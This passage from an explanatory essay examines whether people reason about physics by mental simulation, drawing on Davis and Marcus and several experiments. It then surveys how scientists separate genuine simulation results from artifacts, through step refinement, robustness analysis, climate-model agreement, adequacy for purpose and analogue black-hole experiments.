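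According to the intuitive physics entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), a calculation about movement is a simulation only if its intermediate steps correspond to states that the world could pass through. A program can rotate a drawing 90 degrees by replacing each point (x, y) with (−y, x). It gets the right final position, but it hasn't simulated the rotation because it never represents the drawing partway round.

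### Davis and Marcus's argument

A defender of the theory could say that mental simulations don't have to be realistic. Davis and Marcus give the example of SimCity, a game that may teach children something about capitalism although its financial institutions don't match real ones. They answer that the pictures of the star and the gas are also useful, but readers need other knowledge to interpret them. They infer that simulation accounts for less of people's reasoning than the theory claims. People need other reasoning to separate right results from wrong ones if they take an unrealistic picture literally, or to decide what the picture means if they don't.

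They conclude that a physics engine in the head, if there is one, is probably a small part of a larger system.

Both examples are drawings on paper, and Davis and Marcus cite no experiment showing that mental pictures are unrealistic in the same way. But their opponents, Battaglia and colleagues, accept something close to this, writing that the mental engine gives up some precision and truth to gain speed. Davis and Marcus reply that the engine in the published model was not approximate in this sense. The model's good fit to people's answers is therefore evidence for a more accurate engine than the one the theory describes.

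Other reasoning may have to come before the simulation. In an experiment by Rolf Zwaan and Lawrence Taylor, people read that a carpenter turned a screw, and then that the boards had been connected too tightly. They then found it easier to turn their own hand anticlockwise, or clockwise if the boards had been connected too loosely. They may well have imagined the movement, but to imagine the right one, they first had to work out what the carpenter wanted and which way a screw loosens.

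Someone imagining a weight on a string has to make a similar choice. The string may be taut, slack, tangled or knotted, and a simplification that suits one case is wrong for another. Davis and colleagues consider whether the mind might have several engines, each with its own simplifications. They object that something would still have to choose between the engines and sometimes combine them, which is itself sophisticated reasoning.

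### Models with blanks in them

A picture has to show details that its maker may not know. A row of names, for example, has to put either Ken or Bob ahead, even if the person writing it doesn't know which of them is. In 1983, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that mental models can avoid this problem by leaving some things unspecified. He also allowed them to contain a symbol for "not", so that a person can represent that a cup is not on the table without imagining it somewhere else.

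Davis and Marcus think this creates a dilemma. If a model has to specify everything, people will often be unable to build one. If it can contain "not", we may as well add "and", "there exists" and a way to mark how much of a statement each symbol covers. Other logical words then come free:

A or B = not (not A and not B)

every block is stable = not (there exists a block that is not stable)

The result is equivalent to *first-order logic*, the standard logical system for describing objects, their properties and their relations. It is then unclear why reasoning with such a model counts as simulation rather than deduction from sentences.

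Missing values also stop a simulation from running. The update rule for the falling ball needs a height and a velocity, and can't use "the ball is not on the floor". According to the theory of the mental engine, the engine fills each blank with many different values and runs a complete simulation for each. But sometimes there is no sensible range of values to choose from. Davis and Marcus give the example of an eel in a closed tank. Most people don't know how eels swim, so they can't simulate the ways it might move, but they know it will stay in the tank because things stay in closed containers.

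The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because two systems can express the same statements and still work differently. Shin's diagrams are equivalent to a branch of logic, but they let a reader see at a glance some conclusions that would have to be derived from formulas. Johnson-Laird could say the same about mental models, but he would then need evidence about how people process models with blanks. Davis and Marcus point out that virtually all the evidence for mental simulation comes from situations without blanks.

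### Gears, glasses and a cut pendulum

Some of the clearest evidence that people use mental simulation comes from how long they take to answer questions. In 1996, Daniel Schwartz and John Black showed people two interlocking gears of different sizes, one with a knob on its rim and the other with a groove, and asked whether the knob would meet the groove if the gears turned.

One way to find out is to imagine the gears turning, and the other is to compare distances along the rims, which works because the same length of rim passes the point of contact on both gears. If the large gear has a radius of 3 centimetres and its knob is 60 degrees from the point of contact, then the groove on a small gear with a radius of 2 centimetres has to be 90 degrees from that point, since 3 × 60 = 2 × 90.

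Imagining a larger turn should take longer, while comparing rims should take about the same time for any angle. Schwartz and Black's measurements largely matched these predictions. Schwartz and Black could also influence which method people used by changing the drawing. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the movement, while one that looked like a geometry problem encouraged them to compare the rims.

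People's answers alone would not have revealed the difference, because both methods give the same answer when someone uses them correctly. Davis and Marcus complain that newer studies have relied almost entirely on answers. If a person's answers closely match a simulator's, that may show only that both got the physics right.

Schwartz's experiment with glasses, published in 1999, is stronger evidence for simulation. People were asked about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same level. They had to say which glass must tilt further before the water pours out. Davis and Marcus report that 19 out of 20 people who answered without visualizing the glasses were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

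The narrow glass has to tilt further. If H is the height of a glass, W its width and h the depth of the water, then for a glass at least half full, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ where

tan θ = 2(H − h)/W

A half-full glass starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees if it is as wide as it is tall, and about 72 degrees if it is a third as wide. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* uses a drawing to reach the first figure. At 45 degrees, the water's surface runs from the rim to the opposite corner of the base and so divides the glass in half.

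This result is a problem for the view that we should use other knowledge to tell which results of a simulation are right. Most people's beliefs about the glasses were wrong, and their simulations were better. If they had rejected every simulated result that conflicted with those beliefs, they would have discarded the right answer.

The pendulum experiments show a similar split. Kevin Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul asked people what happens to the weight on a pendulum if someone cuts the string in mid-swing. At the end of a swing, the weight is still for an instant, so it drops straight down. At the lowest point, it is moving sideways, so it flies off horizontally and curves downwards. People who had to draw the path often got even its general shape wrong. People who had to place a bucket to catch the weight, or a blade to cut the string at the right moment, were much more accurate.

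Supporters of simulation can say that the bucket task uses the mental engine, while the drawing task brings out people's mistaken beliefs about physics. The OECS entry notes that many well-known errors largely disappear when people see realistic movement instead of sketches. Davis and Marcus answer that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone can say beforehand which tasks use the engine. Both points seem right. The experiment shows that the same person can have a good prediction available for one purpose and fail to use it for another.

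### Two events judged likelier than one

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, but people often judge that they are. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In the most famous example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

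Simulation ought to protect people from this error. Suppose someone imagines a scene ten times, and a ball lands on the grass in four of those simulations. The ball can't both be hit by a second ball and land on the grass in more than four. If the person ran a separate set of ten simulations for each count, the count for both events could be higher by chance, but it wouldn't be higher on average.

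Ludwin-Peery, Davis and two other colleagues tested this in *Broken Physics* (2020). Sixty people watched short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped before they could collide. People judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. Elsewhere in the experiment, they saw the same clip, sometimes in mirror image, and judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

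On average, 72% of them gave the higher figure to both events happening together. A second experiment, with 180 people, tested three wordings of the question and found no significant difference between them. A third used three new scenes. In one, two balls flew out of tubes towards a bucket, and in another, a ball could bounce off a board into a tube. The last was a still picture of a tower, and the question was whether a red block was heavy and the tower would stay up.

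| Scene | Both together | One alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cannonball, first experiment | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Cannonball, second experiment | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| Two balls and a bucket | 43.2% | 33.1% |
| Ball, board and tube | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Tower with a red block | 44.8% | 40.0% |

Two other experiments by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues also counted against the theory. In one, people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and had to pick which of four pictures of fallen blocks could have come from it. The other three pictures had errors such as an extra block or a block of the wrong colour. People chose correctly 6.33 times out of 14 on average, where guessing would give 3.5. In the other experiment, people saw the start of two processes, such as balls rolling down ramps, and had to say which ball would reach the ground first. They were right 4.77 times out of 12, which is worse than guessing. Ludwin-Peery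 and colleagues had designed the scenes to mislead, but they argue that an engine that moves everything forward on one clock should rarely get the order wrong.

The tower result is the weakest of these. A person might imagine the fall well enough to see that the tower is unstable, but still be unable to recall every block afterwards. The conjunction errors, which appeared in four kinds of scene, are harder to reconcile with a simulation of the whole scene.

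### Leaving out the cannonball

In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) defend mental simulation against this challenge. They accept that people make the conjunction errors, but propose that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question, not the whole scene. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out of the simulation.

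Let h be the chance that the cannonball hits the sphere. Let a be the chance that the sphere ends up on the grass if it is hit, b the chance that it does so if it isn't, and s the chance that a person includes the cannonball. The model then gives

both together: ha

grass alone: s × [ha + (1 − h)b] + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the sphere is over the hole, so it needs a hit to reach the grass, and h is 80%, a is 70% and b is 5%. The chance of both events is then 56%. Someone who always included the cannonball would put the chance of landing on the grass at 57%, which is consistent with that. Someone who always left it out would say 5%. If people include it 87% of the time, their average answer is about 50%, which is an error because landing on the grass can't be less likely than both events together.

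The model also predicts when the error should disappear. If the sphere starts over the grass, b is high, and leaving out the cannonball causes little error. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes, many of them unlike the original ones. Across all 15 scenes, people correctly rated both events together as less likely than one alone, by 5.9 percentage points. But in the four scenes most like the originals, they wrongly rated both together as more likely, by 9 points.

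The best-fitting value of s was 0.87. With s as its only adjustable number, the model's predictions for the 15 scenes correlated at 0.91 with the differences people produced (1 would be a perfect match). People also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. The data can't show whether 13% of people always left out the cannonball or everyone did so 13% of the time.

This explains the cannonball errors well, but it is weaker evidence for simulation than the high correlation suggests. Bass and colleagues took h, a and b from people's own ratings. The model therefore predicts how people combine these judgments, and would work just as well if the judgments came from rules of thumb. It also hasn't been tried on the other scenes. With the tower, it isn't obvious what people would leave out, since the extra claim is about a block's weight.

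The reply also concedes part of Davis and Marcus's argument. Someone has to decide what is relevant before running a partial simulation, and Bass and colleagues leave open how people decide. In this case, deciding is hard without already knowing the answer, because the cannonball is irrelevant only if it misses or if a hit makes no difference.

### When imagining takes too long

Alternatively, people may simulate easy cases and use a shortcut for hard ones. In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 42 students looked at pictures of cups containing marbles and estimated how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The pictures showed 54 combinations of cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling level.

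Students overestimated small angles by about 8 degrees on average and underestimated large ones by about 10 degrees. Li and colleagues compared three explanations. The first was a simulator that averaged 30 runs with slightly disturbed marbles. The second was a simple formula that added up the effects of the four features. The third used the simulator for angles up to about 68 degrees and the formula above that, on the assumption that a longer tilt takes more mental effort to imagine.

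| Model | Correlation with students' answers | Typical error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0.77 | 17.5 |
| Formula only | 0.73 | 12.1 |
| Simulator, then formula | 0.83 | 10.0 |

The combined model was the most accurate, but Li and colleagues chose its settings using the same answers that it then had to match, so the comparison somewhat favours it. The pattern of errors could also be explained more simply by a drift towards the middle of the response scale. Students answered on a slider from 0 to 135 degrees, with a midpoint of 67.5. People who drift towards the midpoint will guess too high below it and too low above it, and the best switching point was 68.2. None of the compared models includes such a drift. An experiment with a longer slider could show whether the switching point moves with the midpoint.

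It's also unclear how a student would know when to switch. Whether the model switches depends on how long its simulation would take, and the only way to measure that is to run the simulation. A student could start imagining the tilt and give up partway, or judge from the look of the cup that imagining it would take too long. Li and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to find out.

According to the OECS entry, updated in 2026, researchers have no strong consensus on how much people simulate, and several current theories combine simulation with rules of thumb such as "If it's tall, it'll fall." Some evidence favors neither simulation nor rules. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that the mind has a special system for physical reasoning, but accepts that the system could work by applying general rules instead of simulating. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding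 by Halely Balaban and Ullman that people can follow only one moving object at a time in imagination, which would mean that nobody imagines ten falling blocks in full.

### A second simulation as a check

Someone who has imagined tilting the two glasses may not know why the wide one poured first. Aronowitz and Lombrozo think this is typical, because a simulation gives an answer without showing which of its inputs produced it or what makes it trustworthy. They suggest running the simulation again with changes. If we imagine the glasses nearly full and then nearly empty, the wide one still pours first, so the water level doesn't affect the order.

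This kind of repetition shows what a result depends on within the simulation, but not whether the simulation is right. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a golfer whose imagined shots land further left than the real ones would. Imagining more shots would only repeat the error, but a real shot would reveal it, and the golfer could then adjust.

Their example from machine learning works in the same way. In Hallucinated Replay, a method Erik Talvitie published in 2014, a program predicts several steps ahead and often drifts into imaginary situations. The method trains it to get from these situations back to what really happened. The program learns from its own simulations and does well in some settings where similar methods struggle, but the correction comes from observing the real outcome.

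A different simulation can be more useful than a repeat of the same one. A reader who takes the drawing of starlight literally expects to see over an index card. This reader could imagine holding up a card, and would probably imagine it blocking the view. That second simulation would correct the drawing. Davis and Marcus move quickly from "reasoning that lies outside this picture" to reasoning that isn't simulation at all, but in this example the reasoning outside the picture is also a simulation.

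The reader still has to decide which simulation to believe. The imagined card deserves more trust because it draws on years of experience with real cards and books, but the reader has to know this to choose it. A third simulation wouldn't help without some reason to trust it too. Disagreement between simulations can show that at least one is wrong, as it did with the three paths of Boeing's submarine, but choosing among them requires evidence about how well each has worked.

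Even noticing a disagreement may require a rule. A person who gives a 37% chance to the sphere landing on the grass and a 45% chance to a hit followed by a landing has contradicted themselves, but they will see this only if they compare the figures and know that the second can't be larger. In the first cannonball experiment, nobody mentioned that clips had appeared twice until the researchers told them, and then only seven people said they had noticed.

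### Learning which results to ignore

People don't have to work out that starlight doesn't weave up and down like the line in a drawing of a light wave. Perhaps they learn to ignore such features, as they learn to read a word without spelling it out. Telling the accurate features from the inaccurate ones would then be fast and automatic, and calling it "reasoning" would be an exaggeration.

There is some evidence that people can learn to interpret their own mental simulations. Aronowitz and Lombrozo cite research suggesting that expert athletes know better than novices when and how to use mental imagery to improve their skills. Davis and colleagues discuss experiments by Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl suggesting that people simply see whether a tower is stable, much as they see that a block is rectangular. If people can learn to see stability, they could presumably learn to see which parts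 of a mental picture to trust.

If people automatically sort what a simulation gets right from what it gets wrong, that would weaken Davis and Marcus's claim that they need *reasoning* to interpret it. They would still need information from outside the simulation. A reader who habitually ignores the wave's height in a drawing of light relies on something the drawing doesn't show, learned from teachers, other diagrams or experience with light.

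Learned habits also have limits, and Davis and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict whether a system that learns from examples will generalize correctly. Someone who has seen many towers fall and many drinks spill still has to combine the two to predict what happens to a cup of coffee on a shaky tower. In the pendulum experiment, people who could catch the weight couldn't draw its path, so their skill didn't carry over even to another question about the same event. The habits that help a reader with familiar diagrams may be just as narrow and fail on unfamiliar ones, where the reader most needs help.

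Long experience doesn't guarantee that people will use what they know, either. Davis and Marcus quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver, who once jumped into a harbour carrying three people's lead weight belts and sank straight to the bottom. She knew that her own belt was just heavy enough to offset her dry suit's buoyancy. She understood her mistake at once afterwards, but hadn't thought of it before she jumped.

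### A small part or one part among several

Davis and Marcus argue that simulation can't interpret itself, and the evidence mostly supports them. But simulation could still be a large part of physical reasoning. William Froude needed a friction formula and a scaling rule to interpret his model ships, but he couldn't use them to work out how much resistance a new hull would meet from its waves. He had to tow the model to find out. Similarly, people who imagine tilting a glass may need other knowledge to set up the problem and trust the result, but the simulation may still give them an answer they couldn't reach without it.

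The psychologist Mary Hegarty holds that people use mental simulation together with other methods, such as rules and breaking a problem into parts. In a 1992 study, she tracked people's eyes as they worked out how a system of pulleys would move. They seemed to imagine one interaction at a time, following the causal chain from pulley to pulley. A rule or habit determines where they look, and they work out each step with a small simulation.

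Davis and Marcus point out that this method wouldn't work for a falling tower, because all the blocks can affect one another at once. They agree with Hegarty that people combine simulation with other kinds of reasoning, but suspect that simulation is less central than she thinks. Their argument about unrealistic pictures can't settle this, since it shows only that simulation needs help from other reasoning. Their better evidence is the range of everyday problems that people seem to solve without simulation. For example, if an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in another city, still locked, its owner can be sure that the shirts she packed are inside without imagining the journey.

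Experiments give a poor idea of how common such problems are. Davis and Marcus note that most studies ask people to predict what will happen next and give them a complete description of the scene, the conditions that suit simulation best. They accept that it is currently difficult or impossible to say how much of people's physical reasoning is done by simulating.

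## How a result is told apart from an artifact

Scientists can check whether a model's result is an artifact in several ways. The easiest check requires only a second run of the same program, and the hardest requires measurements of the target. A result can pass one check and fail another because each exposes a different kind of error.

### Smaller steps

A simple equation for a growing population shows what a second run can reveal:

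dx/dt = x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest number its surroundings can support. From any start between 0 and 1, the true solution rises smoothly towards 1. The Euler method replaces the equation with a rule:

new x = x + Δ × x(1 − x)

What this rule does depends on the length of the step, Δ. These runs all start at 0.1:

| Step | Simulated population |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises smoothly towards 1 |
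| 1.5 | Overshoots 1, then settles there |
| 2.2 | Ends up alternating between 0.75 and 1.16 |
| 2.5 | Ends up repeating 0.54, 1.16, 0.70 and 1.22 |
| 3 | Jumps about and never repeats |

When the population is close to 1, each step multiplies its distance from 1 by about 1 − Δ, where Δ is the step length. A step of 0.5 halves the distance. A step of 2.2 multiplies it by −1.2, so the population lands on the other side of 1 and slightly further away. Above about 2.57, many step lengths make the rule *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences grow into large ones. With a step of 3, two runs that start a millionth apart are completely different after about 20 steps.

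A biologist who ran the program only with a step of 2.5 might report a four-part population cycle. Running it again with a step of 0.5 would show that the cycle came from the step size.

Repeated runs can also show how large an error remains. At time 2, steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give populations of 0.34, 0.39 and 0.42. Each halving of the step roughly halves the error, so the error left in the last run is about as large as the last change, 0.03. The exact answer is 0.45. Some programs make this check as they run. *Varying the explanatory span* (Durán, 2017) describes a satellite simulation that takes two equal steps, then covers the same time in a single step. If the two positions differ by more than a set tolerance, such as 100 metres, the program tries again with a shorter step.

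Refinement shows whether the steps are short enough for the equation, but not whether the equation fits the target. For example, Boeing's three stacked spheres stay up however short the steps are. For some targets, shortening the steps would be a mistake. If the adults of an insect species die before the next year's eggs hatch, the population really changes in yearly jumps, and a cycle in the simulation may also occur in the field. Only someone who knows how the insects live can tell whether the yearly step matches their life cycle or is just convenient for the model.

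### A case with a known answer

Another check is to run the program on a problem with a known solution, as Boeing did with the ball in free fall. The choice of problem matters, because a program can be right on one problem and wrong on others. The population program should stay at 1 if it starts at exactly 1, and it does so with any step, because x(1 − x) is then zero. But with a step of 3, it is wrong from almost every other start.

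Durán's simulated satellite consists of three masses joined by springs, and it orbits a planet about as heavy as Jupiter. The planet's gravity stretches the satellite at each close approach, and friction in the springs turns some of the energy into heat. The orbit starts as a long oval and slowly becomes more circular. Durán calls this trend an artifact of rounding errors, and a better test could settle whether it is.

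But the physics he describes predicts the trend. As the orbit loses energy, half its length, a, shrinks. Friction inside the satellite can't change the total angular momentum, so a(1 − e²) stays the same, apart from the effect of a small exchange with the satellite's spin. Here e is the orbit's *eccentricity*, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very long oval. As a shrinks, e must therefore fall. If e starts at 0.6, as in the simulation, the orbit becomes a circle when a reaches 64% of its original length.

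A programmer could check whether rounding errors contribute to the energy loss by removing the friction from the springs. The total energy should then stay constant, so any steady loss would come from the program. Without a test like this, people can dismiss a true result as an artifact, a mistake as easy to make as accepting a false one.

Passing a test is good evidence only about similar problems. The physics engine that did best with friction in Boeing's tests did worst with a hanging chain.

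### Changing the false assumption

If a result depends on a false assumption, replacing the assumption should change the result. Checking whether a result survives such replacements is called *robustness analysis*. In his influential paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argues that every model of a population contains artificial assumptions, and that it often isn't obvious which results depend on them. He recommends building several models with different simplifications and believing what they agree on.

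His example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two habitats, and every type of organism in it has a tolerance curve of the same shape. Another has a continuous range of conditions and allows a curve of any shape, but fixes the total amount of tolerance. A third adds a gene with two alleles. All three support the claim.

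Two conditions are enough to show the reasoning in the second model. Suppose 70% of years are dry and 30% are wet, and a species has a fixed amount of tolerance to divide between them. Its long-run growth is the product of its growth in each year, so a species that specialized completely in dry conditions would die out in the first wet year. The best division is 70% for dry conditions and 30% for wet. If every individual instead met both conditions during its life, in the same proportions, growth would depend on the average across them, and specializing in dry conditions would be best.

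Levins contrasts this with a fragile result, that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. He reports that it follows from the population equation above, in its general form, and that Egbert Leigh had also found it in a model of predators and prey. But both models assume that a species that grows quickly when it is scarce also crashes quickly when it is overcrowded, which may not be true. Adding predators that kill a fixed share of the population can reverse the result. The equation is then

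dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

where r is the growth rate, K is the largest population the surroundings can support and p is the share killed. In constant conditions, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.2, raising r from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the population from 500 to 750.

Two models can agree because they share a false assumption. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made this worry into a general objection in 1993. According to Levins's summary in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), they argued that if we know at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if we know they are all false, their agreement doesn't make the result true, and if we don't know either way, their agreement proves nothing. Orzack and Sober also thought robustness lacked a proper definition, according to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010).

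Levins replies that models are usually partly true. Let C be the assumptions that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that differ, and R the result. If C and V₁ together imply R, and so do C and V₂, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or …) implies R

If the V's cover every possibility, C alone implies R. This reasoning fails if someone overlooks a possibility, as when someone tries to draw every order in which runners could finish but forgets ties.

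The reply shows which assumptions a result depends on, but R is true only if C is. Levins accepts this, and says that observation is needed both to choose C and to test what follows from it. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) goes somewhat further, arguing that robust theorems can have a degree of confirmation even without direct evidence for them. This seems reasonable if C is already well supported. But if C is a guess, building more models that share it adds no evidence for it.

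### When climate models agree

Climate scientists face this problem with a few dozen large computer models. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, explains that these models all rest on the same basic theory, and some are variants of one another. They tend to make the same errors, so agreement among them may be no stronger evidence than agreement among a dozen or so independent models.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, marks on its maps where models agree. In its sixth report, a place had a "robust signal" if at least 80% of the models predicted the same direction of change in a quantity such as rainfall, and at least 66% predicted a change larger than natural variation. The IPCC doesn't say that these predictions are more likely to be right.

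Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement alone doesn't justify that conclusion. A theorem about juries shows why. If 11 independent models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 models it is right 98% of the time. But if each model has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. Parker notes that even a small shared bias could push the models' chances of being right below 50% if the true change is close to the threshold between two answers.

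Parker's book suggests a more limited use for agreement. Instead of looking at one question, scientists could look at many questions of the same type, such as whether summer rainfall will fall at each of hundreds of places. For 12 independent models, the chance of near-unanimity depends on how good they are:

| Chance that each model is right | Chance that at least 10 of 12 agree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
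| 60% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 89% |

If the models agree almost unanimously on most of the questions, they are probably either very good or very bad at answering them, and agreement can't show which. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks it is reasonable to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that models aren't very bad at yes-or-no questions, because they use well-tested physics and scientists would probably have noticed if they were. That is a good argument for questions similar to those scientists have checked, but it relies on physics and past weather records as well as agreement. Parker also points out that models currently tend to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer.

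Newer models correct some known bugs and omissions in older ones. If a newer model gives the same result as an older one, those faults probably didn't cause it.

### Proving that an assumption doesn't matter

Trying out alternatives covers only the ones that somebody tries. A proof can cover all of them. For the population program, a little algebra gives the gap that remains between the population and 1 after each step:

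1 − new x = (1 − x)(1 − Δx)

If x is between 0 and 1 and the step is no longer than 1, both factors on the right are between 0 and 1, so the population stays below 1 and the gap shrinks. As x grows, 1 − Δx gets smaller, so each step closes at least as large a share of the gap as the one before, and the gap approaches zero.

This covers every starting population between 0 and 1 and every step up to 1, which no number of runs could do. It also shows that the program can be trusted for the final population, which doesn't depend on the step, but not for the time taken to reach it, which does, as the runs with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 showed. The conservation laws behind artificial viscosity similarly help separate results from artifacts in a simulated shock wave.

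A proof covers only what its premises describe, so this one wouldn't apply to a population with a disease that spreads in crowds. Large models are also usually too complicated for anyone to find such a proof, which is partly why Levins recommends comparing several models.

### Comparing the model with its target

Measurements of the target can expose faults that all the other checks miss, such as a force left out of the model. But a model that matches some measurements may still be wrong about other things. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker warns that people who think a good match has "confirmed the model" may trust results that depend on its false assumptions.

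Parker proposes asking instead whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*, meaning that people who use it in a certain way and in certain circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a model to predict whether the sea will rise to a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate if they nearly always get this right with their usual methods and equipment. One correct forecast isn't enough, because it could be luck.

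The definition includes users and methods because the same model can succeed with some and fail with others. A simplification might be harmless with accurate starting data but magnify the errors in rougher data. The purpose also matters. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

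The measurements used to test a model also need this kind of assessment. No thermometer measures the temperature of the whole Earth, so researchers correct and combine readings from thousands of places, and some researchers fill in gaps hundreds of kilometres wide. Parker's book gives the example of a NASA record of yearly temperatures. Its margins of error overlap too much to rank every year since 1880 from hottest to coldest, but it may well be good enough to show that 2015 was hotter than 2000.

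Judging adequacy is harder when nobody knows what the purpose will be. Wallis (2026) makes this kind of objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from microbe research to argue that the standard can fail when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it.

### A target that nobody can reach

In 1974, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation, as if they were slightly warm. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The radiation that fills space, at 2.7 degrees, would drown out its signal. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that real black holes radiate too faintly to test Hawking's calculation directly.

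Physicists have looked for the effect in fluids instead. Thebault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, traces the idea to a 1981 proposal by the physicist William Unruh. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point can't travel back upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. The point where the flow reaches the speed of sound is a *sonic horizon*. The same formula gives the temperature of both kinds of horizon:

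T = ħκ / 2πk

Here ħ and k are constants of nature. For a black hole of mass M, κ is c³/4GM, where c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. For a fluid, κ measures how sharply the flow speeds up relative to sound at the horizon.

In 2016, the physicist Jeff Steinhauer reported seeing the effect in a cloud of ultracold atoms, as pairs of sound waves on opposite sides of the horizon. *Questioning the Recent Observation of Quantum Hawking Radiation* (2018) analysed the published evidence and raised "severe doubts" about it. In 2019, Steinhauer and his colleagues reported another experiment in which the radiation had the temperature the formula predicts.

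Even a flawless experiment on a fluid would leave open what the result shows about black holes. Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that it could support Hawking's prediction if there are independent reasons to think the effect doesn't depend on what the system is made of. The equation for sound treats the fluid as continuous, which is false at the scale of atoms, and Hawking's calculation treats space as continuous, which may be false at a far smaller scale. Theoretical arguments suggest that these small-scale details hardly affect the radiation in either case. If the effect appears in several very different fluids, those arguments become more believable.

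Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, answer that this begs the question, because the experiment bears on black holes only if Hawking's equations describe them, which is what we want to know. William Froude could rely on a similarity law because he knew that the model and the ship both moved through water, and he could tow a real ship to check his method. Nobody has comparable knowledge of black holes or can check the method on a real one.

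This is a strong objection to treating the fluid as a substitute for a black hole, but Dardashti and colleagues already accept that the inference needs outside support. The remaining disagreement is about how good that support is. Experiments can test whether atomic details matter in fluids, but not the step from fluids to space.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses probability theory to show that the support from these experiments levels off as they accumulate. In a simplified example, a physicist gives a 50% chance that small-scale details don't matter in any of these systems. If they don't, every fluid will show the effect, and black holes are 90% likely to radiate. If they do, each fluid has an even chance of showing it, and black holes are 30% likely to radiate. The physicist starts out 60% sure that black holes radiate. One successful experiment raises this to 70%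 and three raise it to 83%, but no number can raise it above 90%.

The 90% and 30% figures already assume a link between fluids and black holes, an assumption Crowther and colleagues reject. A physicist who set both figures at 60% would learn nothing about black holes from testing fluids, however many were tested.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a position in between. They treat the experiments as ordinary arguments from analogy, which depend on relevant similarities between the two systems, and conclude that current experiments provide only limited evidence. Curiel (2021), in *Dumb Hole Disanalogies*, lists differences between the systems. He considers the most serious to be that a black hole's radiation is separate from the spacetime that forms its horizon, while the sound waves are disturbances in the same fluid that forms the sonic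 horizon.

How much these differences matter depends on the question. Hawking's calculation of the radiation uses the shape of spacetime around a black hole, but not Einstein's equations for how matter and energy change that shape. This is why a fluid that doesn't obey those equations can still imitate the radiation. But the equations affect how a black hole shrinks as it loses energy, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a shrinking black hole destroys information, the puzzle that draws many physicists to Hawking radiation.

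A direct test may still be possible if very small black holes exist. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, so one with the mass of a mountain, about a trillion kilograms, would have a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees. Astronomers have searched for the bursts of gamma rays that such black holes should produce as they finish evaporating, but have not confirmed one.
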